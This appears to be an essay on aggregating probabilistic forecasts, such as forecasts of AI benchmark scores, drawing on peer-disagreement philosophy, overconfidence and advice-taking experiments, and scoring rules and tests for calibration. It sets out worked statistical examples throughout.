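If forecasters have different evidence, their average probability tends to be too close to 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that mostly defends plain averaging, gives an example. Two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1. Their combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, so the right probability is 10%, which is lower than either expert's.

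Extremizing pushes the average away from 50% to make up for this missing evidence. The usual method multiplies the average's log-odds by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 turns a probability of 25% into 10%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a more general justification, which extends the rain forecaster of Lindley and colleagues to several experts. If the experts' signals are normally distributed and point in opposite directions depending on whether the event will happen, the log-odds of the best combined forecast are a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. When the signals are independent and the starting probability is 50%, every weight is 1.

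The starting probability matters a lot. If the two experts had started at 10% and each moved to 25%, each would have found 3-to-1 evidence in favour. The combined probability would then be 50%, so extremizing from 25% to 10% would move the forecast in the wrong direction. The size of the extremizing factor is also uncertain. *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post, reports that one research team put the best value for its data between 1.161 and 3.921. The low end would turn 25% into 22%, and the high end would turn it into about 1%.

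Extremizing the probability at every threshold of a distribution narrows its range. If you average the probabilities in the running example and then extremize with a = 2, the median stays at 37% but the 90% range shrinks from 14–69% to 22–57%. This is an improvement if both forecasters had sound ranges and separate evidence.

Extremizing makes an overconfident crowd's forecasts less accurate. Suppose that events to which a crowd gives an 80% chance happen only 65% of the time. The crowd's average squared error on those events is 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Extremizing with a = 2 raises 80% to 94%, and the error rises to 0.31. This crowd's probabilities should instead move towards 50%. Another reason to be careful with extremizing here is that AI forecasters who have all read the same papers have less separate evidence to recover.

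### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers ask what two people should do when they are equally good at judging a question and still disagree. The best-known formal result comes from Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule on different private evidence, their probabilities for an event must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge. This holds even if neither person reveals any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

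Steinhardt and the Hypermind crowd did not meet these conditions. He knew the crowd's forecast, but the forecasters didn't know his. A crowd median isn't the belief of one person who updates by Bayes' rule, and he and the forecasters may not have started from the same prior. Aumann's theorem rules out a stable disagreement between ideal reasoners, so a real one is a sign that somebody has reasoned imperfectly or started from a different prior. The theorem doesn't specify which estimate two people who disagree should settle on.

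Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended giving a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. This time, one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each of them should be about equally confident in the two answers, including the friend who did the sum correctly.

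Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a more general rule. Your probability of being right in a disagreement should be the one you would have given before you worked on the question, conditional on the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. Between peers, that probability is one half. If you would have expected the crowd to be right seven times in ten, it is 30%. You can apply this to forecasts by supposing that one of the two distributions is sound and you don't know which. Giving each a probability of one half then produces the average of the probabilities, with its range of 14% to 69%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends plain averaging for much the same reason.

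Thomas Kelly objected in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. He considers two peers who share the same evidence, which one has judged well and the other badly. If both move to the middle, they end up with the same belief and, on the equal-weight view, are equally reasonable. Kelly thinks the evidence should still count alongside the fact that a peer disagrees, so the person who judged it well has less reason to move.

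The difficulty is that people who reasoned badly are usually just as sure of their reasoning as people who reasoned well. But Kelly's point does suggest looking at the other side's reasoning before choosing a weight, which Steinhardt could not do because he had only the numbers. If the forecasters' comments show that they misread the rules of the question, you have reason to stay closer to your own number. If they mention a training method you had never considered, you should probably move more than halfway toward theirs.

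*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) shows that the answer may lie outside the range between the two opinions, contrary to what the arguments above suggest. The paper's rule multiplies the two people's odds. If you think an event is 70% likely and a peer says 60%, the rule gives 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%, which is above both. The peer's 60%, though lower than your number, still favours the event and may come from evidence you lack. The rule treats 50% as neutral, and it double counts any evidence the two of you share.

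Combining two forecasts of a benchmark score can also give a result higher than either one. Suppose you and the crowd both started from an estimate of 15%, with a 90% range of about 5% to 40%, based on a well-known chart. You then found one reason to expect faster progress and moved to 25%, while the crowd found a different reason and moved to 30%. With the spreads from the running example, multiplying the two forecasts and dividing by the shared starting point gives a median of 32%. If you had both found the same reason, you would have no reason to go above 30%.

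### When the other answer looks absurd

A forecast can deserve some weight even when it seems ridiculous to you. If your range stops at 45% and the crowd's median is 52%, you may be wrong to conclude that the forecasters don't know the subject.

Christensen accepts this kind of reasoning in a variant of the restaurant case, where the friend announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill. The total printed on the bill shows that the friend is wrong, without any reliance on your own arithmetic. A predicted benchmark score above 100% can be rejected in the same way, as can a predicted record below one that a laboratory has already published. Elga's rule gives the same result, because you would have said beforehand that anyone who gave an impossible answer had probably made the mistake.

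A median of 52% is possible, and the only evidence against it is your own range, which the disagreement calls into question. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your ranges are far too narrow, with a true spread 2.4 times what you state, and a 20% chance that the same is true of the crowd. Assume too that the errors are independent. Learning that the crowd's median is 52% then raises both chances to only about 22%, so a median just outside your range is weak evidence that either set of ranges is too narrow.

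If the crowd forecasts 80%, the chance that its ranges are far too narrow rises to 54%, and the chance that yours are too narrow rises to 52%. A large disagreement is therefore evidence against both you and the crowd. You can put most of the blame on the crowd only if you had better reason to trust yourself beforehand. If you have a good record that puts your own starting chance at 5% instead of 20%, the chances after the same disagreement are 72% for the crowd and 19% for you.

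Elga argued that if you could count every disagreement as the other person's mistake, you would soon have a long list of their mistakes and conclude that you were the better judge, without having checked any answers.

Supporting arguments can have the same flaw. The projection that reaching 40% on MATH would take 10^35 parameters assumed that no new method would appear, while the crowd's forecast of 52% relied on one. The projection was therefore not the independent evidence against 52% that it appeared to be.

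### Deferring, splitting the difference or holding firm

The best policy depends on r, the ratio of the crowd's typical error to yours, and on ρ, the correlation between the two errors. If both forecasts are unbiased, then in units of your own typical error, keeping your forecast gives an error of 1, adopting the crowd's gives r, and averaging the two equally gives ½√(1 + r² + 2ρr).

| Crowd's typical error, r | Defer | Split, ρ = 0 | Split, ρ = 0.6 | Hold firm |
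|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

With independent errors, splitting the difference is the best of the three policies unless one side is at least 1.7 times as accurate as the other. With a correlation of 0.6, it is best only when the crowd's typical error is between about 0.81 and 1.23 times yours. The stronger argument for splitting is that you rarely know r. In the table, an even split is never more than 36% worse than the best policy, while wrongly deferring or holding firm can double your error.

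Steinhardt therefore needed more than a belief that the Hypermind forecasters were somewhat better than he was to justify deferring to them fully. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors and his, deferring would beat averaging the two forecasts only if their typical error was less than about four-fifths of his.

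## Experiments on ranges that are too narrow and advice that is discounted

How far you should move towards a crowd's estimate depends on how large your own errors are, and people judge that poorly. Psychologists have studied this for decades by asking people for ranges around numbers they don't know exactly, such as the length of the Nile. In separate experiments, psychologists show people somebody else's estimate and measure how far they move their own towards it.

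### Ranges that miss too often

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three faults that are often all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing 15 of your 20 forecasts were close when only 10 were. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure your beliefs are accurate, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. According to the paper, people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. The earlier calculations assumed they contain it exactly half the time, so the widening factor of 2.4 was not an extreme case.

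On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but also wrongly believe they are worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Overprecision, or being too sure that an estimate is accurate, is more persistent. Forecasting a new benchmark is hard, so a newcomer may be too willing to assume that the crowd knows better and still give a range that is much too narrow.

Part of the shortfall in coverage comes from inconsistent widths. Suppose that half of your 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. Their average width is right, but if errors follow a bell curve, they will contain only about 79% of outcomes, because widening a range adds less coverage than narrowing it by the same amount removes. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that this variability contributes, but that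 the main cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

Overconfidence also depends on how you ask for a range. You can ask for an 80% range directly, or ask separately for a number that the answer has a 90% chance of exceeding and a number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The two requests are logically the same, but in a study cited in an essay that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, the direct ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and the ranges built from separate bounds 57%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the direct ranges would have to be 2.5 times as wide to contain the answer 80% of the time, and the others only 1.6 times as wide.

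People may not believe the ranges they give. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments, which found that people's confidence in their own 90% ranges could be 50% or less, and that the ranges contained the answer even less often. The width hardly changed when the instructions asked for a higher or lower level of confidence. If people give much the same range whatever the label, they will look badly overconfident when the label is 90% but not when it is 50%. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Budescu and Du, 2007) reports this pattern, with 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide.

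So a platform that displays the middle half of a distribution may be showing its most trustworthy part. For your own forecasts, you could also state a 50% range and multiply its width by 2.4, instead of trying to imagine the 5th and 95th percentiles. But in a reply printed with the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron wrote that no mathematical fix would work consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot. He added that he didn't know this literature well.

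### Why the ranges are narrow

People are much less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. In two experiments by Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the probability that a given range contained the answer.

The same three psychologists later offered an explanation based on small samples, in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (2007). In a simple version, you want a range for next year's best score on a new benchmark, so you recall four similar benchmarks and use their lowest and highest scores. If the new benchmark is no different in kind from those four, its score will fall between the two extremes only three times in five. In general the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1) for n remembered cases, so you would need 19 cases before the extremes made a 90% range. Judging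 somebody else's range is easier because you only have to estimate what share of the cases you remember fall inside it. A small sample makes that estimate noisy but not too high on average.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, identified the error more precisely. They asked people about quantities with a known distribution, such as the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. A good answer has to allow both for differences between workers' commutes and for the person's own uncertainty about what a typical commute is. In three experiments, people gave distributions about as spread out as the real ones, so they hadn't allowed for their uncertainty about where the real distribution was centred.

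This omission can greatly reduce how often your range contains the outcome. Suppose scores on comparable benchmarks vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and you give a 90% range based only on that variation. If your estimate of the centre is typically off by 10 points, the range will contain about 75% of outcomes. If it is typically off by 20 points, the range will contain about 54%, close to the rate in the trivia experiments.

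Soll and colleagues conclude that people are aware of their ignorance but don't know how to express it as a distribution. Alpert and Raiffa, who ran some of the first of these experiments, implored their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" and to admit what they didn't know. On Soll and colleagues' account, such urging looks unpromising because people would readily admit their ignorance but wouldn't know how far to spread the fractiles.

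It also matters for measuring overprecision. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a comparison of people with large language models that counts a distribution as overprecise if it is narrower than the true one. This standard is lenient, because the people in Soll and colleagues' experiments would roughly have met it while still being overconfident.

### Asking for the whole distribution

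Many forecasting platforms ask for a full distribution, which should help if people's ranges are too narrow because they have to produce two end points. Haran's doctoral dissertation tested a method that divides all the possible values into intervals and asks people to assign a probability to each. Ranges built from these answers contained the truth more often than ranges people stated directly, and in some cases the overconfidence disappeared.

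Hu and Simmons (2023) expected a similar effect but found the reverse. Participants in their 10 studies predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and some also gave a distribution. Giving one usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Haran checked how often the truth fell inside ranges taken from the distribution. Hu and Simmons used ratings, stated likelihoods and bets to check how sure people were of their single best prediction. Filling in a distribution could therefore give a platform a better range but also make you more confident in your own number when you compare it with the crowd's.

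### Professionals and practised forecasters

Economists who forecast for a living have more reason to be good at this than students answering trivia questions for a small payment, but they are also overconfident. Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked them to spread probabilities over intervals for quantities such as output growth, much as in Haran's method. Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts. On average, the economists were 53% confident in their forecasts and right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when they were completely certain, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. More experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more confident, so experience did not eliminate overconfidence. The economists' errors fell on both sides, so they resemble Ann more than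 Carla in the earlier example.

*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and co-authors, reports a more mixed result from the same survey. It compares each forecaster's squared errors with the variance of the stated distribution, using forecasts from 1982 to 2022. The ratio of squared error to variance should average 1, and a higher ratio means overconfidence. It was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, but below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, which means those forecasts were underconfident. The standard errors were large, and for inflation they never ruled out a ratio of 1.

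A ratio of 2 to 4 in variance is a factor of 1.4 to 2 in width. On a bell curve, the economists' 90% ranges for the longer horizons would then contain about 59% to 75% of outcomes, which is poor but better than the trivia results. Liberty Street Economics also reports that the result changes a good deal depending on how a few probabilities are turned into a smooth distribution, which is a reason for some caution about both studies. The effect of the horizon matters more for AI forecasts. A four-year forecast like the one for MATH is far beyond the horizon at which the economists became overconfident.

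*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a survey in which experts gave 75% ranges for four quantities. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside those ranges. Laypeople did worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Infections and deaths were well above what most experts had predicted, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was milder than experts had forecast. A forecaster who misjudges the course of a pandemic will probably miss on all four questions, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would. The same is true of questions about different AI benchmarks, because a single advance in training can raise every score.

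The most encouraging evidence comes from a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of participants. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that confidence roughly matched accuracy, exceeding it by about 3 percentage points overall and by about 1 among trained forecasters who worked in teams. But these forecasters mostly gave probabilities for listed outcomes, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. People are much less overconfident in that format than when they give ranges, as Soll and Klayman found when they compared ranges with choices between two answers. A platform's good record on yes-or-no questions therefore isn't strong evidence that its ranges for benchmark scores are wide enough.

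### What feedback and numbers can repair

Telling people how their forecasts turned out helps. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, ran two experiments in which people forecast inflation, which the public usually overestimates. Learning the actual figure reduced both this bias and their overconfidence. The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had apparently learned from it and weren't just being more careful while someone checked.

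Feedback in ordinary life seems to do less to reduce overprecision. People are wrong all the time and remain overprecise, so Moore and Schatz, in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, suspect that such feedback corrects the problem only partly. Benchmark forecasters are worse off than most because someone who forecasts a score four years ahead waits four years for a single result, and may be using quite different methods by then.

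Practising with 90% ranges on trivia questions is quicker, and a correction factor from trivia is better than nothing, but it's a weak substitute for one from AI questions because overprecision may not carry over from one task to another. Li (2024) measured overprecision in baseball forecasts, abstract reasoning puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and followed up ten months later. Overprecision might be a stable trait, depending on how one elicits it, but different measures of it agreed less than they should have.

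Combining several people's ranges is another possible fix. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating Multiple Probability Intervals to Improve Calibration*, reanalysed ranges from earlier experiments, including Soll and Klayman's, and found that several simple ways of combining them reduced overconfidence. The simplest method, a quantile average, works because the combined range is as wide as the typical individual range but has a more accurate centre.

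How much averaging helps depends on how far the members' errors cancel. If ten people each give 90% ranges that contain half of the outcomes, and their errors are independent, the averaged range will contain about 97% of outcomes, so it is too wide. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it will contain only about 60%. People answering trivia questions often know different things, so their errors are probably closer to independent than those of people forecasting AI.

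### How far people move towards advice

Most experiments on advice follow the same steps. A participant, whom researchers call the judge, gives an estimate. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, often just another participant, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

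If you first say 25%, hear 52% and settle on 33%, you have moved 8 of a possible 27 points, so your weight is 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0, averaging the two estimates gives 0.5, and adopting the advice, as Steinhardt did, gives 1. The weight can be misleading when the advice is close to your first estimate. If you say 25%, hear 26% and settle on 27%, your weight is 2. It also doesn't measure how wide your final range is.

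People usually give an adviser's estimate less than half the weight when they revise their own. *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) puts the average at about 0.4. Ilan Yaniv, in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), found that people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more heavily, and that advice improved accuracy, but by less than it could have. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but can't see the adviser's, though knowing more of the reasons for your own estimate doesn't make it more likely to be right.

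A judge who discounts advice modestly still gets most of its benefit. If the judge and adviser are equally good and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces the judge's typical error from 1 to 0.76, compared with 0.71 for an even split.

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, showed that the average weight hides a more harmful habit. Many judges choose one of the two estimates, usually their own, and lose the benefit of averaging. Imagine ten judges, of whom six keep their own number, two adopt the adviser's and two split the difference. Their average weight is 0.3, though none of them moved 30% of the way, and their typical error as a group is 0.95, so they get hardly any of the gain from averaging. Steinhardt's complete deference and a sceptic's complete refusal both give up that gain, even if one looks humbler than the other.

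Professionals also seem to favour their own information. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) used the Survey of Professional Forecasters and split each forecaster's revisions into the part that public information could explain and the rest. They found strong overconfidence in private information in every model they fitted. This is what you would expect if people trust information more because only they have it, though the study was not an advice experiment.

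### Advice that seems too far away

Yaniv also found that the weight of advice fell as the advice got further from the judge's own estimate. But Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of Distance Between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization*, ran six experiments and found low weights for very close advice as well as for very distant advice. Judges who heard a number near their own often saw no reason to change it. Overall, judges still moved their estimates more as the advice got further away, even where the weight fell. For example, a judge who starts at 25% would move about 8 points if they gave a weight of 0.3 to advice of 52%, and 11 points if they gave a weight of 0.2 to advice of 80%.

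It is reasonable to give somewhat less weight to advice that is far from your own estimate, but a large gap is evidence against your estimate as well as the adviser's. If you discount a crowd forecast only when it disagrees sharply with yours, it will help you least on the questions where your estimate is most wrong.

### Trusting advisers who sound certain

A narrow range can make a forecast more persuasive. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) told people the correct answers to factual questions, then asked them to choose between two estimates. Most people preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300" as an estimate of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, although only the second range contains the true number, 159. The preference is understandable, because the first range is much more informative and nearly right, but it gives forecasters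 who want to please an audience a reason to make their ranges too narrow. A proper scoring rule is supposed to remove that incentive.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found a similar preference for overconfident financial advisers over better calibrated ones. Learning the adviser's record changes this, at least when the record is easy to see. In the first of two studies in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), confidence helped accurate advisers, but people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In the second, information about accuracy was missing or cost money, and confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see the record of a more confident adviser.

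However, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a range or a numerical probability. A crowd forecast therefore needn't lose readers' trust by giving an honestly wide range.

### From trivia questions to benchmark scores

Most of these experiments used general-knowledge questions, whose answers somebody already knows. A future benchmark score also depends on events that haven't happened, such as an AI lab's decision to publish. Moore and Schatz acknowledge, in a passage quoted in *The three faces of overconfidence*, that people rarely have to state confidence intervals in daily life. Some of the error in the experiments may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the task. Regular users of a forecasting platform are familiar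 with it, but so were the economists, who were still overconfident at long horizons. The direction of the error therefore probably carries over to AI forecasts better than its size does.

The advice experiments are further from Steinhardt's situation, because the adviser is usually one person of about the judge's own ability, while Steinhardt faced a crowd. Albert Mannes (2009), in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, found that people give more weight to the opinion of a larger group, but don't increase the weight as much as they should. His participants' errors were also probably more independent than those of AI forecasters. If two equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.6, giving the other's forecast a weight of 0.3 makes the error only 2% larger than weighting both equally.

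The usual discount adds a lot of error when the other forecaster is much better than you. If the crowd's typical error is half of yours, with the same correlation, giving its forecast a weight of 0.3 makes your error 60% larger than if you simply adopted that forecast. Laboratory results don't show whether a particular crowd is that good at forecasting benchmark scores.

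## How a track record is scored and how many resolved questions it takes

A crowd's record on resolved questions is evidence of how well it forecasts, but that record can mislead in several ways. Most records of benchmark forecasts are short enough that luck could explain much of the crowd's score.

### Where the outcomes fell

Coverage is the simplest check, but it ignores whether the misses were above or below the range. That is why Ann and Carla, the invented forecasters from earlier, got the same 60% coverage. The outcome's percentile within the forecast shows which side it fell on. If a forecast has a 90% range of 30% to 73% and the result is 73%, the outcome fell at the 95th percentile.

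A calibrated forecaster's outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on, so a histogram of them is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe what other shapes suggest. A U shape usually means the ranges are too narrow, because too many outcomes land near the ends. A hump in the middle means the ranges are too wide, and a triangle tilted to one side means the forecasts are biased. Ann's histogram would have extra outcomes at both ends. If Carla's forecasts are bell-shaped, all ten of her outcomes fall above the 74th percentile.

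These shapes are hard to see in a short record. With 20 questions and ten bars, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least one empty bar nearly 80% of the time. For small samples, it is better to sort the percentiles and plot the share of outcomes at or below each one. Perfect calibration appears as a diagonal line, and Gneiting and colleagues consider this plot adequate if departures from the diagonal are large.

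Flawed forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts, each made by one of three imaginary forecasters picked at random. One always forecast half a standard deviation too high, another half a standard deviation too low, and the third gave ranges 1.3 times as wide as they should have been. Every forecast was wrong, yet the 90% ranges contained 89.5% of the outcomes and the histogram looked flat. Similarly, a crowd that forecast language benchmarks too low and robotics benchmarks too high could look well calibrated if the two were pooled.

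A forecaster can also be calibrated by being vague. In the same simulation, a forecaster who ignored all current information and always gave the long-run distribution had coverage of 90.7%, but their ranges were about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

### Scoring a forecast

Proper scoring rules reward both qualities at once. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether any system will pass 50% by a certain date, the usual choice is the Brier score. For numeric questions, the two most popular are the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. In the versions below, lower is better:

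- Brier score: (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't
- logarithmic score: −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result y
- CRPS: ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, where F(z) is the forecast's probability of a result no higher than z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the result was no higher than z and 0 otherwise

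The CRPS treats every possible score z as a yes-or-no question, "Will the result be z or lower?", and adds up the forecast's Brier scores on those questions. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

Suppose two forecasters each give a bell curve with a median of 52%, but one has a 90% range of 45% to 59% and the other 31% to 73%. Their standard deviations are 4.26 and 12.77 percentage points. The logarithmic score for a normal forecast is ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2, where σ is the standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations between the median and the result. If the result is 70%, the narrow forecast misses by 4.23 standard deviations and scores 2.37 + 8.95 = 11.3, while the wide one misses by 1.41 and scores 3.47 + 0.99 = 4.5. The CRPS values are much closer together, at 15.6 and 11.7.

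If the result is 54%, the narrow forecast does better by 1.0 on the logarithmic score and by 1.7 on the CRPS. Its forecaster would need about seven such results under the logarithmic score, but only a little over two under the CRPS, to make up for the single miss at 70%.

The difference arises because the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the actual result, and a bell curve's density falls quickly in the tails. The logarithmic penalty grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If the result were 88%, twice as far from the median, the narrow forecast's CRPS would about double, to 33.6, but its logarithmic score would more than triple, to 38.2.

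Neither treatment is clearly right. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, and these scores are more sensitive to small probabilities. But they also let one very bad forecast dominate a short record. To prevent extreme scores, Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every numeric forecast, according to its *Scores FAQ*. On a scale of 0% to 100%, this would limit the narrow forecast's penalty for a result of 88% to about 9.2. For a record of 20 questions, it seems sensible to report both scores and to be suspicious of any ranking that depends on which one you use.

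Often the only record of an individual's forecast is a 90% range. The interval score can still grade it, by adding the width of the range to a penalty of 20 times the distance by which the result fell outside it. If the result is 70%, a 14-point range that misses it by 11 points scores 14 + 20 × 11 = 234, while a 42-point range that contains it scores 42.

### What to compare the score with

A score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who correctly gives an event a 60% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Metaculus simulated how its crowd would have scored on 64 of its yes-or-no AI questions if the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. The simulated score was worse than the crowd's actual score of 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

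Metaculus also compares forecasts with a flat distribution, which a crowd can beat without knowing much. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 31% today, was 15% a year ago, and the question is about a year from now. The table gives the CRPS for the two forecasts above and for some simple alternatives:

| Forecast | Result of 54% | Result of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Median 52%, range 45% to 59% | 1.4 | 15.6 |
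| Median 52%, range 31% to 73% | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Flat from 0% to 100% | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| Flat from 31% to 100% | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| No change (31%) | 23.0 | 39.0 |
| Same gain in percentage points (47%) | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| Same gain in log-odds (53%) | 0.6 | 16.6 |

The flat distribution from 0% to 100% puts almost a third of its probability on scores below the existing record, which are impossible. Leaving them out produces a baseline that beats both forecasters if the result is 70%. The "trend continues" baseline also depends on how it is defined. Extending the trend in percentage points gives 47%, and extending it in log-odds gives 53%, so whoever scores the track record should choose the scale before seeing the results.

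A forecast of no change is probably a weak baseline for a new benchmark, but it can be surprisingly good in other fields. Gneiting and colleagues tested it on wind speed two hours ahead. They turned the latest reading into a distribution by adding the method's 19 most recent errors to it, and the resulting 90% ranges contained 89.2% of the outcomes. The same approach would work for a trend line, given enough past errors from similar benchmarks.

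For someone in Steinhardt's position, the most relevant comparison is between the crowd's forecasts and his own. The crowd may be more or less accurate than he is, whether or not it beats mechanical baselines such as a trend line.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a crowd's 90% ranges really contain only 70% of outcomes, and the questions are independent. You decide in advance to reject the crowd's claim to be calibrated if the number of hits is no higher than some cut-off c. The chance of rejecting it is

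P(hits ≤ c) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where n is the number of questions, p is the true coverage and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. Setting p to 0.9 gives the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of rejecting a crowd that is calibrated after all. Setting p to 0.7 gives the chance of catching the overconfident one.

| Questions | Reject at or below | False alarms | Catches 70% coverage |
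|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 hits | 1.3% | 35% |
| 10 | 7 hits | 7.0% | 62% |
| 20 | 15 hits | 4.3% | 76% |
| 40 | 32 hits | 4.2% | 94% |

With ten questions and the stricter cut-off, the overconfident crowd passes about two-thirds of the time. Moving the cut-off to 7 detects the overconfidence more often but produces five times as many false alarms. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. If true coverage is 80%, the 20-question test detects it only 37% of the time.

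So passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose you initially think coverage is equally likely to be 90% or 70%. A failure on 20 questions would raise the probability that coverage is 70% to about 95%. A pass would lower it to 20%, and a pass on ten questions with the stricter cut-off would lower it only to 40%. The exact count is more informative than whether the crowd passed. A crowd with 16 hits out of 20 passes, but that count is about one and a half times as likely at 70% coverage as at 90%.

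Banks have the same difficulty, even though a bank collects about 250 outcomes a year, far more than a benchmark forecaster can hope for. Banks estimate, for example, a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred, then count the days on which they did. Bank Underground's *Testing the test* (2016) compares samples of 250 and 1,000 days and shows that a bad model is less likely to pass with the larger sample, or with a less extreme loss level. Pajhede (2015) notes that the standard tests often fail to reject bad models when the simulated data resemble real returns.

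Checking a less extreme range doesn't always make overconfidence easier to detect, though. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain 70% of outcomes will have 50% ranges that contain about 33%. A test that rejects calibration when 6 or fewer of 20 outcomes fall inside the 50% ranges would catch this overconfidence only half the time, and would wrongly flag a well-calibrated forecaster 6% of the time. A record that keeps only the middle half of each distribution, the part that Metaculus displays, is therefore less useful for detecting overconfidence than one with the 90% ranges.

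### When one advance moves several benchmarks

The calculation so far treats every question as a separate test, which isn't realistic when a single advance in training can raise many scores at once.

The formula for the effective number of forecasters also works for questions. If hits on any two questions have correlation r, then n questions give about as much information about coverage as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, 20 questions are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about three, and 100 questions to only 3.3. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, however many questions there are. With r = 0.1, 20 questions are equivalent to about seven.

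The test in the table then becomes less reliable. In one common model of dependence, the beta-binomial, each batch of questions has its own hit rate, which varies at random around the true coverage. With r = 0.3, the false-alarm rate for 20 questions rises from 4% to about 16%, and the chance of detecting 70% coverage falls from 76% to about 51%. Other kinds of dependence would give different numbers, and you can't tell from a short record which kind you have.

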